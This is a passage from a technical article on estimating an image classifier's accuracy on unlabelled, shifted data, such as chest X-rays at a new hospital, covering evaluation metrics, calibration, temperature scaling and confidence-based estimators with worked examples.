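| Mean estimation error | Σ\|*e*<sub>i</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>\| / *n* | how many percentage points the estimate is off, on average |

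Correlation and error can give opposite verdicts. Take five invented test sets:

| True accuracy | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |

Each estimate is exactly 50 percentage points plus half the true accuracy, so *r*, R² and ρ all equal 1. But the estimates are off by 15 points on average, and the error is largest where the classifier is least accurate. If the safety officer had set the limit at 75%, no estimate would have fallen below it, even for a classifier that is wrong half the time.

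Doubling each estimate and subtracting 100 would correct all five, but finding this formula requires labelled shifted data, and it works on new data only if the same linear relationship between estimate and accuracy holds there.

R² can also be calculated by comparing the estimates directly with the true accuracies, without first fitting a line. It is then 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the accuracies from their mean. For these five test sets, that is 1 − 1,375/1,000 = −0.375, whereas fitting a line first gives an R² of 1. A negative value means that guessing the mean accuracy, 70%, every time would have given a smaller total squared error.

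R² and ρ can disagree too. *ODP-Bench* shows three plots in which each point is a trained network:

| Pattern in the plot | R² | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A few networks with very low accuracy dominate the line | 0.912 | 0.475 |
| The score falls steadily as accuracy rises | 0.881 | −0.911 |
| The score rises with accuracy, but not along a straight line | 0.475 | 0.793 |

The benchmark uses ρ as its main measure for this reason. The middle row is the most dangerous case for a monitor because R² hides the fact that the correlation is negative. Operators who saw only the R² of 0.881 would take a rising score to mean higher accuracy when accuracy was falling.

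But ρ gives accuracies of 80.3%, 80.2% and 80.1% as much weight as 80%, 60% and 40%, and it is unaffected by an error that is the same for every test set. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) compared average confidence with difference of confidences, which is source accuracy minus the fall in average confidence. For a fixed classifier, the two measures differ only by a constant, so they had the same ρ for each of the twelve networks in the study. Their errors can still differ. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) applied both measures directly to natural shifts and found a mean error of 9.2 points for average confidence and 7.2 for difference of confidences.

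Mean estimation error is the closest match to what the hospital's head of department needs, but an average can hide a pattern in the errors. Average confidence was off by less than 5 points on some of Guillory and colleagues' photograph collections and by far more on sketches and artistic renditions. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, the error of average confidence generally grew as the distribution of predicted classes shifted further. Taking the absolute value of each error also hides whether the estimate was too high or too low. On natural shifts, the confidence-based estimates in Guillory and colleagues' tests were nearly always too high, which is more dangerous for a patient than an estimate that is too low.

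A method that detects nothing can also have a low mean error. If accuracy on every test set lies between 78% and 82%, a method that always outputs 80% is never off by more than 2 percentage points. A useful test report therefore includes the mean error, the average signed error, the largest error, a rank correlation, and a plot of estimates against true accuracies.

### The test protocol

Since nobody can check an estimate on data without labels, researchers use labelled data and pretend that the labels are missing:

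1. Freeze the classifier, measure its accuracy and scores on source data, and set any thresholds.
2. Collect labelled test sets that differ from the source data, and hide their labels.
3. Compute the scores on each test set and turn them into an estimate of accuracy.
4. Reveal the labels and compute the true accuracy on each test set.
5. Compare the estimates with the true accuracies.

In their 2023 study, Deng and colleagues used 95 synthetic test sets for each group of networks, made by applying 19 types of corruption, such as blur and changes in contrast, to the original test images at five strengths each. They then added natural test sets, such as sketches or paintings of the same objects, to the plot to see how far these lay from the line fitted to the corrupted images.

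Medical test sets can reflect real differences between sites. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, trained and validated a skin lesion classifier on one collection and tested their performance estimates on seven others from different institutions. For brain scans, they used 88 cases from one scanner as source data and 565 cases from 12 other scanners as test data. In both tasks, no patient appeared in both the source and test data.

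Success in such a test is evidence that the score will work on similar shifts, but it doesn't guarantee success on every future shift. Li and colleagues note that unlabelled data do not determine performance without assumptions about how the validation data relate to the new data. When the shift is severe, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

### Design faults and their remedies

The 95 points in a plot of corrupted test sets provide less evidence than 95 independent points would, because they all come from the same images and each type of corruption supplies five of them, at different strengths. If the errors at those five strengths have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, and errors for different types of corruption are independent, the average of all 95 errors is about as precise as the average of 23 independent ones (95 / (1 + 4 × 0.8)).

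Li and colleagues tested classifiers on 197 shifted test sets, but 190 of these are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and only seven come from other institutions. One of their significance tests has 3,151 degrees of freedom, which implies 3,152 paired comparisons, or 16 per test set. A t-test treats these comparisons as independent, so the tiny p-value overstates the evidence. The improvement is large and may well be real. The error in estimating the F1 score fell from 21 points to 14.

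The remedy is to resample whole groups. For the corrupted images, this means drawing 19 corruption types at random, allowing repeats, keeping all five strengths of each, and recomputing the statistic. Repeating this a thousand times gives a spread of results that measures the uncertainty. If the test sets come from several original datasets, one should resample the datasets in the same way. If they all come from one dataset, resampling cannot show whether the result would hold on another.

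Pooling different types of shift causes a separate problem, because each type may have its own line relating confidence to accuracy. Suppose average confidence, in percent, equals 45 plus half the accuracy for blurred images, and 30 plus half the accuracy for noisy ones. The correlation is perfect within each type. But an average confidence of 75% means an accuracy of 60% if the images are blurred and 90% if they are noisy, and the hospital may not know which type it has.

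Guillory and colleagues found with real data that a score can correlate with the loss of accuracy and still predict accuracy badly. They tested two versions of a score based on how easily a second classifier could tell source images from shifted ones. Across all natural test sets and networks, only the confidence-based measures correlated more strongly with the loss of accuracy. Yet when they fitted a line to corrupted images and used it to predict accuracy on the natural sets, the two versions gave the worst estimates of all, with mean errors of 21 and 34 points. The correlation came from a line fitted using the natural sets' labels, which differed from the line fitted to the corrupted images.

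Mixing networks can have a similar effect. According to *ODP-Bench*, some earlier studies computed correlations only among networks of the same design and mostly got values above 0.95. Correlations within one design don't show whether researchers can use a score to compare different designs. Researchers can avoid both problems by plotting each type of shift and each design separately, reporting a statistic for each, and testing any fitted line on types of shift not used to fit it.

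The range of accuracies in the test also affects the correlation. Suppose a method's estimates equal the true accuracy plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected R² then depends on how widely the true accuracies vary:

| Standard deviation of the true accuracies | R² | Mean estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.94 | 4 points |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 4 points |
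| 2 points | 0.14 | 4 points |

The method is equally good in all three rows, but it can look useless when the test sets span a narrow range of accuracies. Adding nearly unrecognisable images widens that range and can make the method look excellent. The hospital cares most about accuracies near its limit of 75%, so it should ask for the method's error on test sets in that region and for the range of accuracies used to calculate any correlation.

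When the range is narrow, random variation in the measured accuracies matters too. One test set in *ODP-Bench*, taken from the CelebA collection of faces, has 180 images, so a measured accuracy of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. If the networks' accuracies differ by less than that, much of their ranking may be due to chance. Larger test sets help, as do confidence intervals for the true accuracies.

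Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a threshold, a network layer or a combination of methods because it worked well on the shifts they use to test it. Li and colleagues, for example, combine different methods for different tasks and metrics. If researchers make such a choice after seeing the test errors, the error they report will be too low.

To prevent this, Guillory and colleagues held out whole families of shifts. They put digital distortions, noise and weather effects in one group, blur and a few other corruptions in a second, and natural shifts in a third. They fitted their lines on one group and tested them on another. The separation wasn't perfect, since speckle, a form of noise, was grouped with blur.

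The results depended heavily on how much the held-out shifts differed from the tuning shifts. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and spreads of a network's internal features on two datasets. With lines fitted to the first group of corruptions, the Fréchet distance and the change in average confidence each predicted accuracy on the second group with a mean error of 3.9 points. On natural shifts, the error rose to 11.3 points for the Fréchet distance but only to 5.0 for the change in confidence. A test that held out only corruptions would have shown the same error for both methods. The held-out shifts should therefore differ from the tuning shifts at least as much as the hospital's X-rays might.

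A test needs to compare the method with simply reusing the source accuracy as the estimate. In Guillory and colleagues' tests, that estimate was off by 23 points on natural shifts, so an error of 5.0 points was a large improvement. If accuracy at a hospital had fallen by only 2 points, reusing the source accuracy would give a better estimate than a method with an error of 5 points.

A method can beat this baseline and still be far too inaccurate for any decision about safety. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong, reusing source accuracy was off by 87 points, and the best method fitted to corrupted images was still off by 39.

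The baseline also matters when comparing classifiers. Across the networks that Deng and colleagues tested on ImageNet-V2 for their 2025 paper, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.709 with accuracy, and difference of confidences had 0.988. Difference of confidences includes each network's source accuracy and nearly equals it when the shift is small. Much of the improvement may therefore come from source accuracy, which the researchers knew before they looked at any shifted data. Ranking the networks by source accuracy alone would show how much.

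## Calibration, and when the average score equals accuracy

If a classifier's confidence is calibrated on the live data, its expected confidence on that data equals its accuracy, however good or bad the classifier is. This is a stronger result than tests on labelled data can give, because those tests can only show that average confidence followed accuracy on the shifts the researchers tried.

### Why calibrated scores average to the accuracy

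Let *S* be the confidence of a randomly chosen live prediction, and let *C* be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The classifier is calibrated on the live data if

P(*C* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s* for every confidence value *s*

For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The result then takes two lines:

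accuracy = P(*C* = 1) = E[P(*C* = 1 | *S*)]

= E[*S*] = expected confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its chance of being right at each confidence level equals that confidence. Its average confidence then equals its expected accuracy. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 600 of 1,000 X-rays a confidence of 0.9 and the other 400 a confidence of 0.6. It should get about 540 + 240 = 780 right, which is an accuracy of 0.78, the same as its average confidence.

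Every probability here refers to the live data. A classifier calibrated on its validation data meets the condition only if it is also calibrated on the live data.

### Errors that cancel out

Average confidence can also equal accuracy when the classifier isn't calibrated. All it takes is

E[P(*C* = 1 | *S*) − *S*] = 0

which means that overconfidence at some scores offsets underconfidence at others. Suppose half the X-rays have confidence 0.9 but the classifier is right on only 70% of them, and the other half have confidence 0.7 but it is right on 90%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%. A radiologist who checked only the low-confidence X-rays would be checking the more reliable half.

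Afrin and Shihab (2026) construct a more extreme case in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Half the predictions are scored 0.25 and are right 75% of the time, and the other half are scored 0.75 and are right 25% of the time. The average score and the accuracy are both 50%, even though every score is off by 50 percentage points.

Errors that cancel this month may not cancel next month. If 80% of next month's X-rays have confidence 0.9 and 20% have 0.7, average confidence rises to 86% while accuracy falls to 74%, even though the chance of being right at each confidence value hasn't changed. If a classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy for any mix of confidence values, as long as the chance of being right at each value stays the same. This is also true for only the predictions above or below a threshold.

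### Expected calibration error

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average absolute gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>m</sub>/*n*) · |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *n* is the total. The 1,000 validation X-rays from the running example might look like this:

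| Confidence | X-rays | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 200 | 60.0% | 65.0% | −5.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 84.0% | 75.0% | +9.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Above 0.90 | 500 | 97.6% | 89.0% | +8.6 points | 4.3 points |
| All | 1,000 | 86.0% | 80.0% | +6.0 points | 8.0 points |

The ECE is 8 points, while average confidence is only 6 points too high, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the other two. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

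|accuracy − average confidence| = |Σ (*n*<sub>m</sub>/*n*)(accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>)| ≤ ECE

Afrin and Shihab prove the same bound without bins. It applies only when both sides of the inequality are computed on the same data, so an ECE of 8 points on the validation X-rays doesn't limit the error for the 10,000 live ones. The hospital would need labels for the live X-rays to compute their ECE.

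The ECE also depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, it equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 6 points in this example. With many small bins, chance inflates it. If the hospital used 20 bins of 50 X-rays each, even a perfectly calibrated classifier with these confidences would have an ECE of about 3 points.

### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

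A low ECE does not mean that the scores carry any information. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. Here are two invented sets of confidences for a classifier that is right 80% of the time:

| | Constant confidence | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
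| Confidence of correct predictions | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Confidence of wrong predictions | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average confidence | 80% | 58% |
| ECE | 0 points | 42 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.178 |

The Brier score in the last row is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The two sets have similar Brier scores because poor calibration raises the score in one and uninformative confidence values raise it in the other.

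The second set is easy to repair if some labels are available. Changing 0.60 to 1 and 0.50 to 0 makes it perfectly calibrated without changing the ranking. No transformation can repair the first set, because its scores don't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. It is also useless for monitoring, because the average confidence would still be 80% if accuracy fell to 60% next month.

### What Kivimäki and colleagues proved

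Researchers had long used average confidence as a simple baseline for new methods to beat, without examining the theory behind it. Kivimäki and colleagues examined that theory in a 2024 preprint, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in January 2025. They assume that the classifier is calibrated on the live data.

Under that assumption, they proved that average confidence is an unbiased estimator of accuracy, so its errors average out to zero across many batches. The proof is a longer version of the two-line derivation above. They also proved that the estimator is consistent, meaning it gets closer to the true accuracy as the batch grows. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the average of *n* independent confidences is at most 1/(4*n*). The standard deviation is therefore at most 5 points for 100 X-rays and 0.5 points for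 10,000.

Kivimäki and colleagues also derived intervals for the accuracy of a particular batch. If the scores are calibrated, each prediction is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability equal to its confidence. If the tosses are also independent, the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is like a binomial distribution except that each toss can have its own probability. With three predictions at confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, and the chance that exactly two are right is

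(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4) + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.444

For larger batches, a computer can calculate the distribution of the number of correct predictions almost instantly. Its mean is Σ*s*<sub>i</sub> and its variance is Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>). Suppose a batch has 300 X-rays with confidence 0.95 and 200 with confidence 0.55. The expected number of correct predictions is 285 + 110 = 395, or 79%. The variance is 14.25 + 49.5 = 63.75, so the standard deviation is about 8. The 95% interval runs from about 379 to 411 correct predictions, or from 76% to 82%.

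To test the intervals, Kivimäki and colleagues generated artificial confidences and drew each outcome at random, using the confidence as its probability. In 10,000 trials for each batch size from 100 to 500, the 95% intervals contained the true batch accuracy roughly 95% of the time. Intervals from NannyML, an open-source monitoring library whose developers include two of the paper's authors, were much too wide.

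This test could not show what happens when confidence is miscalibrated, because the data were calibrated by construction. The intervals account for chance in which predictions turn out correct, but they assume the probabilities are right. For the 1,000 validation X-rays in the table above, the method would give an interval of about 84% to 88%, but the true accuracy is 80%. With 100 times as many X-rays, the interval would be more misleading, because it would shrink to about 0.2 points either side of 86% and the six-point error would remain. The intervals also ignore mistakes in the labels used for calibration, and they are too narrow if errors come in clusters, for example because a patient was scanned several times.

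### When average confidence beat other estimators

Kivimäki and colleagues then compared average confidence with two other methods, difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence. They trained seven kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks, on artificial data with two features and two classes. To create covariate shift, they raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60% in steps. The best boundary between the classes was a straight line in one setting and a curve in the other. At each level of shift they drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases.

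They ran each method on the raw confidences and again after isotonic regression, a calibration method that fits an increasing step function from scores to observed frequencies. The table gives the mean estimation error in percentage points, averaged over all classifiers and levels of shift:

| | Straight boundary, raw | Straight boundary, calibrated | Curved boundary, raw | Curved boundary, calibrated |
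|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

Calibrated average confidence had the lowest overall error in both settings. Its error was smallest for classifiers that stayed calibrated. With a straight boundary and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.6% at the heaviest shift. Average confidence was off by 1.1 points, which is close to the sampling noise in a batch of 500. Average thresholded confidence was off by about 6 points, while reusing the source accuracy would have been off by 3.1.

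In other cases, another method was more accurate than average confidence. For a random forest with a straight boundary at the heaviest shift, calibrated average confidence was off by 2.9 points and uncalibrated thresholded confidence by 1.6. For a nearest-neighbour classifier at the same shift, difference of confidences on raw scores had the smallest error, at 1.5 points.

All three methods failed for logistic regression with the curved boundary. Its calibration error rose from 0.1 points before the shift to 27.2 points at the heaviest shift. Accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, but calibrated average confidence was still about 79%. At every level of shift, the classifier's accuracy equalled the share of one class, which suggests that it predicted that class every time. This is an example of the constant score described above, which is calibrated on source data but doesn't change when the data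 shifts.

Across classifiers and levels of shift, the error of calibrated average confidence correlated strongly with calibration error, at 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the curved one. The 0.99 is largely due to logistic regression and naive Bayes, which failed in the same way. Some correlation is unavoidable, since calibration error limits how far average confidence can be from accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that using average confidence turns the problem of estimating accuracy into one of calibration. They suspect that differences in calibration error, which earlier studies did not report, also explain why those studies disagreed about whether calibrating the scores first helps.

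### Temperature scaling

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a classifier's scores after training, using labelled data held back for the purpose. There are dozens of methods, and *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark, compares them on how much they reduce calibration error and whether they damage the model's predictive performance. The best-known method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised. It divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

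confidence = largest value of softmax(*z*/*T*)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. Dividing the logits by *T* has the same effect as raising each softmax output to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the X-ray with outputs 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 means taking the square roots, 0.93, 0.30 and 0.22, and rescaling them to 0.64, 0.21 and 0.15. The classifier still predicts pneumonia, but with confidence 0.64 instead of 0.86.

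Temperature scaling keeps the largest output the largest, so it never changes a prediction or the accuracy. With three or more classes, it can slightly change how X-rays rank by confidence, because each confidence depends on all the outputs. Developers choose *T* by minimising the log loss on the validation data.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's scores using a single number, can correct much of its miscalibration. It cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 6.3 to 2.0 for a DenseNet on ImageNet. It did not help on a set of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already below 1 point. Guo and colleagues assumed throughout that the validation and test data came from the same distribution.

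### Why calibration on source data may not carry over

A classifier can give a confidence of 0.8 to several kinds of input that it gets right at different rates. Suppose that half the validation X-rays with this confidence come from younger patients, for whom the classifier is right 90% of the time, and half from older patients, for whom it is right 70% of the time. Overall it is right on 80% of them, so the confidence is calibrated. At a hospital where 80% of the X-rays with this confidence come from older patients, its accuracy at this confidence is only 74%. The mix of patients has changed but the relationship between images and correct labels has not, so this is covariate shift, and reweighting the source data to match the new mix can sometimes correct for it.

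Without some assumption about the shift, no method can guarantee calibration on unlabelled data. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two scenarios that have identical inputs and scores. Predictions are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method has to give the same accuracy estimate in both, so it is off by 25 points or more in at least one.

### Measurements of calibration under shift

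Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019. They fitted temperatures on clean validation data, then corrupted the test images in 80 ways. For a model that predicts clicks on adverts, they replaced a growing share of the input values with random ones. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on most corrupted images, but the ECE stayed large under strong corruption, and the advert model's calibration got worse. An ensemble that averaged the outputs of ten separately trained networks worked better on images, with a median ECE of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet.

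More recent tests also give mixed results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers under simulated cloud, and Afrin and Shihab tested language models that grade answers, fitting the temperature on one task and applying it to another. The table shows the ECE on shifted data with and without a temperature fitted on source data:

| Shifted data | ECE without temperature scaling | ECE with temperature scaling |
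|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images, median | 12.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Corrupted ImageNet images, median | 10.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Advert clicks with randomised inputs, median | 9.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Satellite images under cloud, one network | 40.0 points | 40.3 points |
| Language models grading a new task, mean | 39.3 points | 28.1 points |

A low expected calibration error (ECE) on source data is a poor guide to calibration on other data. In a test on digits, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE of 1.5 points on the source collections after calibration and 16.2 points on a different collection.

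Calibrating on source data can increase calibration error after a shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image networks with three older ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, this offset the newer networks' underconfidence, and their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence in advance, so it can no longer offset the effect of the shift. For EVA, one of the newer networks, scaling raised the ECE by 3.4 points on the most heavily corrupted images.

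The hospital can't rely on underconfidence to protect it. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, calibration error and classification error rose together again, even for the newer designs.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested which calibration methods work under real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including breast scans from different scanners and chest X-rays from two collections with different patients, scanners and disease rates. The most reliable way to calibrate a single network was to add a few photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. Temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a method designed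 for shift.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on source data, probably because the unrelated images raise the fitted temperature and so lower confidence everywhere. Lower confidence would help only if the network would otherwise be overconfident on the live data. For ensembles, the extra images often did harm, and calibrating each network in the ordinary way before averaging worked better.

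*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), the test closest to the running example, fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, and applied them to another, MIMIC-CXR. The ECE improved slightly at best. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushed probabilities towards the extremes and made the classifier more confident in its wrong predictions in all four combinations of model and disease. A radiologist who checks only low-confidence X-rays could then miss more errors, even if the ECE improved.

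If average confidence is six points too high on the hospital's live X-rays, as it was on the validation data, then live accuracy is 73%, the same figure that the difference-of-confidences method gives. But the gap between confidence and accuracy could just as well have grown, shrunk or changed sign at the new hospital, and the validation data can't show whether it did.

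## Methods that turn scores into an accuracy estimate

The 73% estimate depends on an assumption about the live X-rays that the hospital cannot check. Other methods make different assumptions and give estimates from 69% to 79% for the same 10,000 X-rays. The table below shows how the live confidences are spread, which helps explain why the estimates differ. The validation figures come from the calibration example, and the live column is invented to match the average confidence of 79%.

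| Confidence | Share of validation X-rays | Accuracy on validation X-rays | Share of live X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 20% | 65% | 31% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30% | 75% | 51% |
| Above 0.90 | 50% | 89% | 18% |

Four simple methods turn these numbers into an estimate:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Exact if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 79% | 79% | average overconfidence on the live X-rays is zero |
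| Difference of confidences | 80% − (86% − 79%) | 73% | average overconfidence is the same on source and live X-rays |
| Average thresholded confidence | 100% − 31% | 69% | as many correct predictions fall below the threshold as wrong ones above it |
| Reweighting | 0.31 × 65% + 0.51 × 75% + 0.18 × 89% | 74% | accuracy at each confidence level is the same on source and live X-rays |

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

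Average overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. On the validation X-rays it is six points. For the live X-rays, by definition,

live accuracy = live average confidence − live overconfidence

Only the last term, live overconfidence, is unknown. Average confidence sets it to zero, while difference of confidences sets it to the source value, which gives 79 − 6 = 73%. Subtracting the seven-point fall in average confidence from the source accuracy gives the same result. The difference of confidences estimate is too high by the amount that overconfidence has grown. If it has grown from 6 to 15 points, true accuracy is 64%, so average confidence is 15 points too high and difference of confidences is 9 points too high. With a source overconfidence of 6 points, difference of confidences is the more accurate method whenever live overconfidence is above 3 points.

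*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for this method with a sign error. It adds live confidence minus source confidence to the source error. For the hospital, that would give an error of 20 + 79 − 86 = 13%, or an accuracy of 87%, and the estimated accuracy would rise as confidence fell. The correct formula adds the fall in confidence to the source error, which gives an error of 20 + 7 = 27%.

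Guillory and colleagues also used the fall in confidence as the input to a fitted line:

loss of accuracy = *a* + *b* × fall in average confidence

The direct method is the special case *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If labelled shifted data gave *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.3, the hospital's seven-point fall would translate into a 9.1-point loss of accuracy, and the estimated accuracy would be 71%. This estimate assumes that the line fitted to the labelled data also holds for the live data, rather than that overconfidence stays constant.

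A change in the set of classes needs a further adjustment. For shifted datasets that contain only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Guillory and colleagues dropped source images of the missing classes and took each confidence as the largest output among the remaining classes. The hospital could do the same only if it knew which classes never occur among its patients.

### Counting scores above a threshold

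Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence, which counts the examples with confidence above a threshold instead of averaging the confidences. It sets the threshold from the source error, as described earlier for the trust score. Here the threshold is 0.70, because the validation error is 20% and 20% of the validation confidences are below 0.70. On the live data 31% are below it, so the estimated accuracy is 69%.

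As with the trust score, the estimate is right only if false alarms and missed errors cancel out. If *S* is the confidence and *t* the threshold, then

accuracy = P(*S* ≥ *t*) + P(correct, *S* < *t*) − P(wrong, *S* ≥ *t*)

The method reports only P(*S* ≥ *t*), so it is exact when the last two terms are equal. On the validation X-rays they are equal by construction:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
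| Confidence 0.70 or above | 670 | 130 | 800 |
| Confidence below 0.70 | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

This balance may not hold on the live data. If accuracy at each confidence level has stayed the same, 2,015 of the 3,100 live predictions below the threshold are correct and 1,473 of the 6,900 above it are wrong. True accuracy is then 69% + 20.2% − 14.7% = 74.4%, so the estimate of 69% is more than five points too low.

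Reweighting also gives 74.4%. It averages the source accuracy at each confidence level, weighted by that level's share of the live data. This amounts to recalibrating the scores on source data and then averaging them over the live data. The method can fail if the assumption is wrong or the levels are poorly chosen. In one artificial test, Garg and colleagues found that it recovered the true accuracy with more than five bins of equal width but not with 100 bins that each held the same number of examples.

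Even without shift, the threshold has sampling error, because the hospital sets it from only 1,000 X-rays. Garg and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimate on new source data is off by at most 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2*n*)). For *n* = 1,000 X-rays and a probability of 95%, this worst-case error is 9.4 points. A standard-error calculation from the table above gives about 1.6 points.

The count and the average respond to different changes. If half the live X-rays dropped from confidence 0.99 to 0.90, average confidence would fall by 4.5 points and the count would stay the same. If a tenth of them dropped from 0.71 to 0.69, the count would fall by 10 points and the average by 0.2 points. The count is robust to a few implausibly high confidences but sensitive to small changes near the threshold.

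Garg and colleagues also tried entropy as the score. Using entropy or temperature scaling can change the estimate only with three or more classes, because with two classes both leave the ranking unchanged.

### A shift that the threshold method handles, and one that it does not

Garg and colleagues proved that the threshold method estimates accuracy correctly for one simple family of shifts. In an X-ray version with two classes and invented numbers, each image contains real evidence for the right diagnosis, and the strength of that evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across images. Each image also has a mark in the corner that usually matches the right diagnosis but points to the wrong one on 10% of source X-rays. The classifier has learned to use both the evidence and the mark.

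The classifier is correct and confident when the mark agrees with the real evidence. When the mark misleads, the classifier is wrong if the real evidence is weaker than 4. Its confidence is lowest when the strength of that evidence is near 4, and is below the threshold when the strength is between 2 and 6. Each range covers 40% of the misleading X-rays, so on source data 4% of all predictions are wrong and 4% are below the threshold.

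At the new hospital, the mark is misleading on half of the X-rays. There, 20% of predictions are wrong and 20% have scores below the threshold, so the accuracy estimate of 80% is exact. The proof works because the shift changes only how many X-rays belong to each group, not what the X-rays within each group look like. It does not depend on the classifier's calibration.

The method fails if the evidence itself becomes weaker. If its strength at the new hospital ranges from 0 to 5, the classifier is wrong on 80% of the misleading X-rays, but only 60% of them, those with strengths from 2 to 5, fall below the threshold. True accuracy is then 60%, while the estimate is 70%. The estimate is too high because the live data no longer include X-rays with strengths between 5 and 6. The classifier got those right with low confidence, which had offset its confident mistakes in the estimate. Garg and colleagues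 show the same failure in their own example.

### A separate correction for each class

All the methods so far apply one correction to every prediction, which works badly when some classes are much rarer than others. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) report in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* that a network trained on such data tends to mistake rare classes for common ones but not the reverse. Its predictions of common classes are then overconfident, and its predictions of rare classes are underconfident. A correction that lowers every confidence makes the rare-class predictions even more underconfident.

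Their remedy is to calculate the correction separately for each predicted class. In this version of the running example, the two diseases share a row to keep the table short:

| Predicted class | Share, validation | Average confidence, validation | Accuracy, validation | Share, live | Average confidence, live | Estimated live accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60% | 92% | 78% | 40% | 85% | 85 − 14 = 71% |
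| Either disease | 40% | 77% | 83% | 60% | 75% | 75 + 6 = 81% |
| All | 100% | 86% | 80% | 100% | 79% | 77% |

The single correction of six points gives an accuracy estimate of 73%. Correcting each predicted class separately gives 77%, because the live data contain more predictions of disease, for which the classifier is underconfident. This second estimate is exact if overconfidence within each predicted class is the same on source and live data, even if the mix of predicted classes changes.

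The threshold method can likewise use a separate threshold for each predicted class, chosen so that the share of that class's validation predictions below the threshold equals the share that are wrong. For "healthy", that share would be 22%. Temperature scaling can also use one temperature per predicted class. The method picks the temperature after the classifier has chosen a class, so the prediction never changes.

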